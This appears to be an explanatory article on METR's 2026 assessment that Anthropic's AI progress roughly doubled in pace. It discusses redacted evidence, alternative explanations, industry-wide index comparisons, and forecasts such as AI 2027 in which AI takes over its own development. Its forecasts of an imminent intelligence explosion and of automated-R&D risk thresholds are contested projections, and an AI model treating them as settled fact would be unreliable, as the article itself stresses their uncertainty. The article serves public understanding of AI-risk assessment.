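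The main calculation uses the AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's overall judgement is more cautious than that statistical interval, which measures how precisely the scores determine the two slopes but doesn't account for the possibility that the index itself is misleading. METR thinks Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This judgement covers only well-specified tasks.

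Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes, with great uncertainty, about 80% of the present acceleration to the use of AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and Anthropic would have sped up by about 20% without it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also thinks other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

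Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, they estimated on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the company by the same amount. If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments and AI makes the other half 12 times as fast, the whole project finishes only 1.8 times as fast.

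Some of the staff METR quotes gave other reasons. dprkay (2026) points out in a LessWrong commentary, *dprkay's Shortform*, that two of the 11 researchers named hiring as the biggest factor or one of the two biggest. A third researcher's preferred explanation appears in the public version only as a redacted "non-AI factor".

Such gaps are the report's main weakness. METR gave Anthropic about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

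METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement far more than they should on a question this important. Its team disagreed about how to read the evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered one of the report's co-authors a job during the project. The co-author declined, but under METR's new rules would have had to withdraw from the work. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it depends on their cooperation for access.

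The hidden evidence could raise or lower METR's estimate of the acceleration. METR lists reasons why the estimate may be too low, including signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months. It may be too high because the AECI favours tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. The speed-up is a ratio of recent growth to that earlier growth, so if Anthropic's normal pace were 20% higher than the one METR measured, the speed-up would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6.

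### A jump or a steeper slope

Before METR's assessment, the best public evidence that progress at Anthropic had sped up was Claude Mythos Preview, which scored far above the company's earlier models in April 2026. Anthropic estimated how much its pace had changed, and *Over eight months of progress in two* shows how much that estimate depended on where the company placed the point at which the pace changed.

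| Bend placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The second row measures little more than the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. A single very good model produces an extremely steep slope over so short a time, as GPT-4 did when it came out 104 days after ChatGPT.

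Anthropic's scores might also have jumped once with Mythos, perhaps because the company trained a larger model, and then risen at the old rate. Zvi Mowshowitz was sceptical of this explanation but accepted that the public models were compatible with it.

The unreleased models make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate. METR had scores for three of them, which it calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and those scores continue the steep climb after Mythos. Anthropic finished training the three models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimated speed-up only slightly, from the 1.7 in Anthropic's safety document for Claude Haiku 5.5 to METR's 1.9.

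Including unreleased models can also distort the slope unless every model is dated the same way. Suppose companies usually take two months to release a finished model, and a line runs from one model's release to the end of a later model's training. A year's progress then appears to take ten months, which makes the slope 20% steeper.

dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that the data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. If the steeper slope starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos, on the assumption that researchers need time to benefit from a new model, the figure is 1.69. dprkay's own guess is that Anthropic moved at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and only recently reached double. The error bars are wide enough for noise to produce such patterns, and dprkay suspects that benchmark indices may tend to form straight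 lines anyway, since people write new tests in response to the latest models.

Another objection is that large-scale reasoning training, rather than coding agents, may have caused the bend. In November 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 break occurred at OpenAI, whose slope roughly doubled when it introduced reasoning models and which came to dominate the record. Anthropic's slope did not change then, but it roughly doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic moved to the front. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's acceleration may be the same effect of reasoning training, a year later.

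Reasoning training is a good explanation of why the bend began in late 2025, and METR allows for other causes in that period. The explanation fits 2026 less well. Anthropic already had a reasoning model in February 2025, eight months before the bend, although it may not yet have trained such models on a large scale. The pretraining curve Anthropic published in December also turns from nearly flat to falling in 2026, which reasoning training can't explain because it comes after pretraining.

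Revenue illustrates how growth in a total can speed up even when growth in each part doesn't. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the revenue rose.

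The public ECI allows a rough check of whether progress has sped up across the whole field, because its two fixed points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, divide the time since GPT-4 into three periods that can be compared.

| Period | Gain | Interval | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8 | 15 months | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 | 20 | 14 months | 18 |
| GPT-5 to the best model of early December 2026 | 23 | At most 16 months | At least 17 |

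Progress clearly sped up in 2024, but the pace has not come close to doubling again since. The middle period includes the jump to reasoning models, so it doesn't measure only the later pace, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year since late 2024. But if even that rate had doubled in October 2025, the leading model would now score above 180 instead of 173.

OpenAI's figures are consistent with this more modest picture. On its internal version of the index, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, 17% faster than Epoch AI's 14, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI published this figure two weeks after METR's assessment, with much more of the underlying data. Its researchers still value their coding agents highly. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would give up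 40% of their team for three months to keep them.

Anthropic could have doubled its pace while the field as a whole sped up only a little, particularly if Anthropic started from behind. Another reason for the gap is that the public index excludes unreleased models.

### How forecasters use the pace

A measured speed-up shortens a forecast in proportion. If a level of ability is two years away at the old pace, it is about 18 months away at 1.3 times that pace, 13 months at 1.9 times and eight months at three times. METR's range therefore includes most of the possibilities between a small revision and an alarming one. If the faster pace comes from AI, it should also keep rising as the AI improves. If it started at 1.9 times the old pace and doubled every year, the same two years of progress would take nine or ten months.

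Few forecasters had expected a rate this high. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and that METR's result is several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over its own development.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November, five days after METR's assessment. Its main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research. All the forecasters behind it now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Previously, the earliest of their median forecasts was the start of 2029. The update puts the chance that AI will outperform leading experts at virtually every task by the end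 of 2027 at between 35% and 65%. Mother Jones reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the group, wrote that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all".

These forecasts assume that AI will improve at research as fast as it has on well-specified tasks, although much of research can't be checked against known answers. Naam thinks this assumption is mistaken, because agents inside OpenAI and Google complete far shorter real tasks than extrapolations from benchmarks imply. The forecasts also assume that nothing will slow progress, although the recent gains came with enormous increases in spending and computing power that may not continue.

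METR looked for obstacles in algorithms, computing power and data, and saw none that would stop Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident of this, because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times as it learned more. METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.
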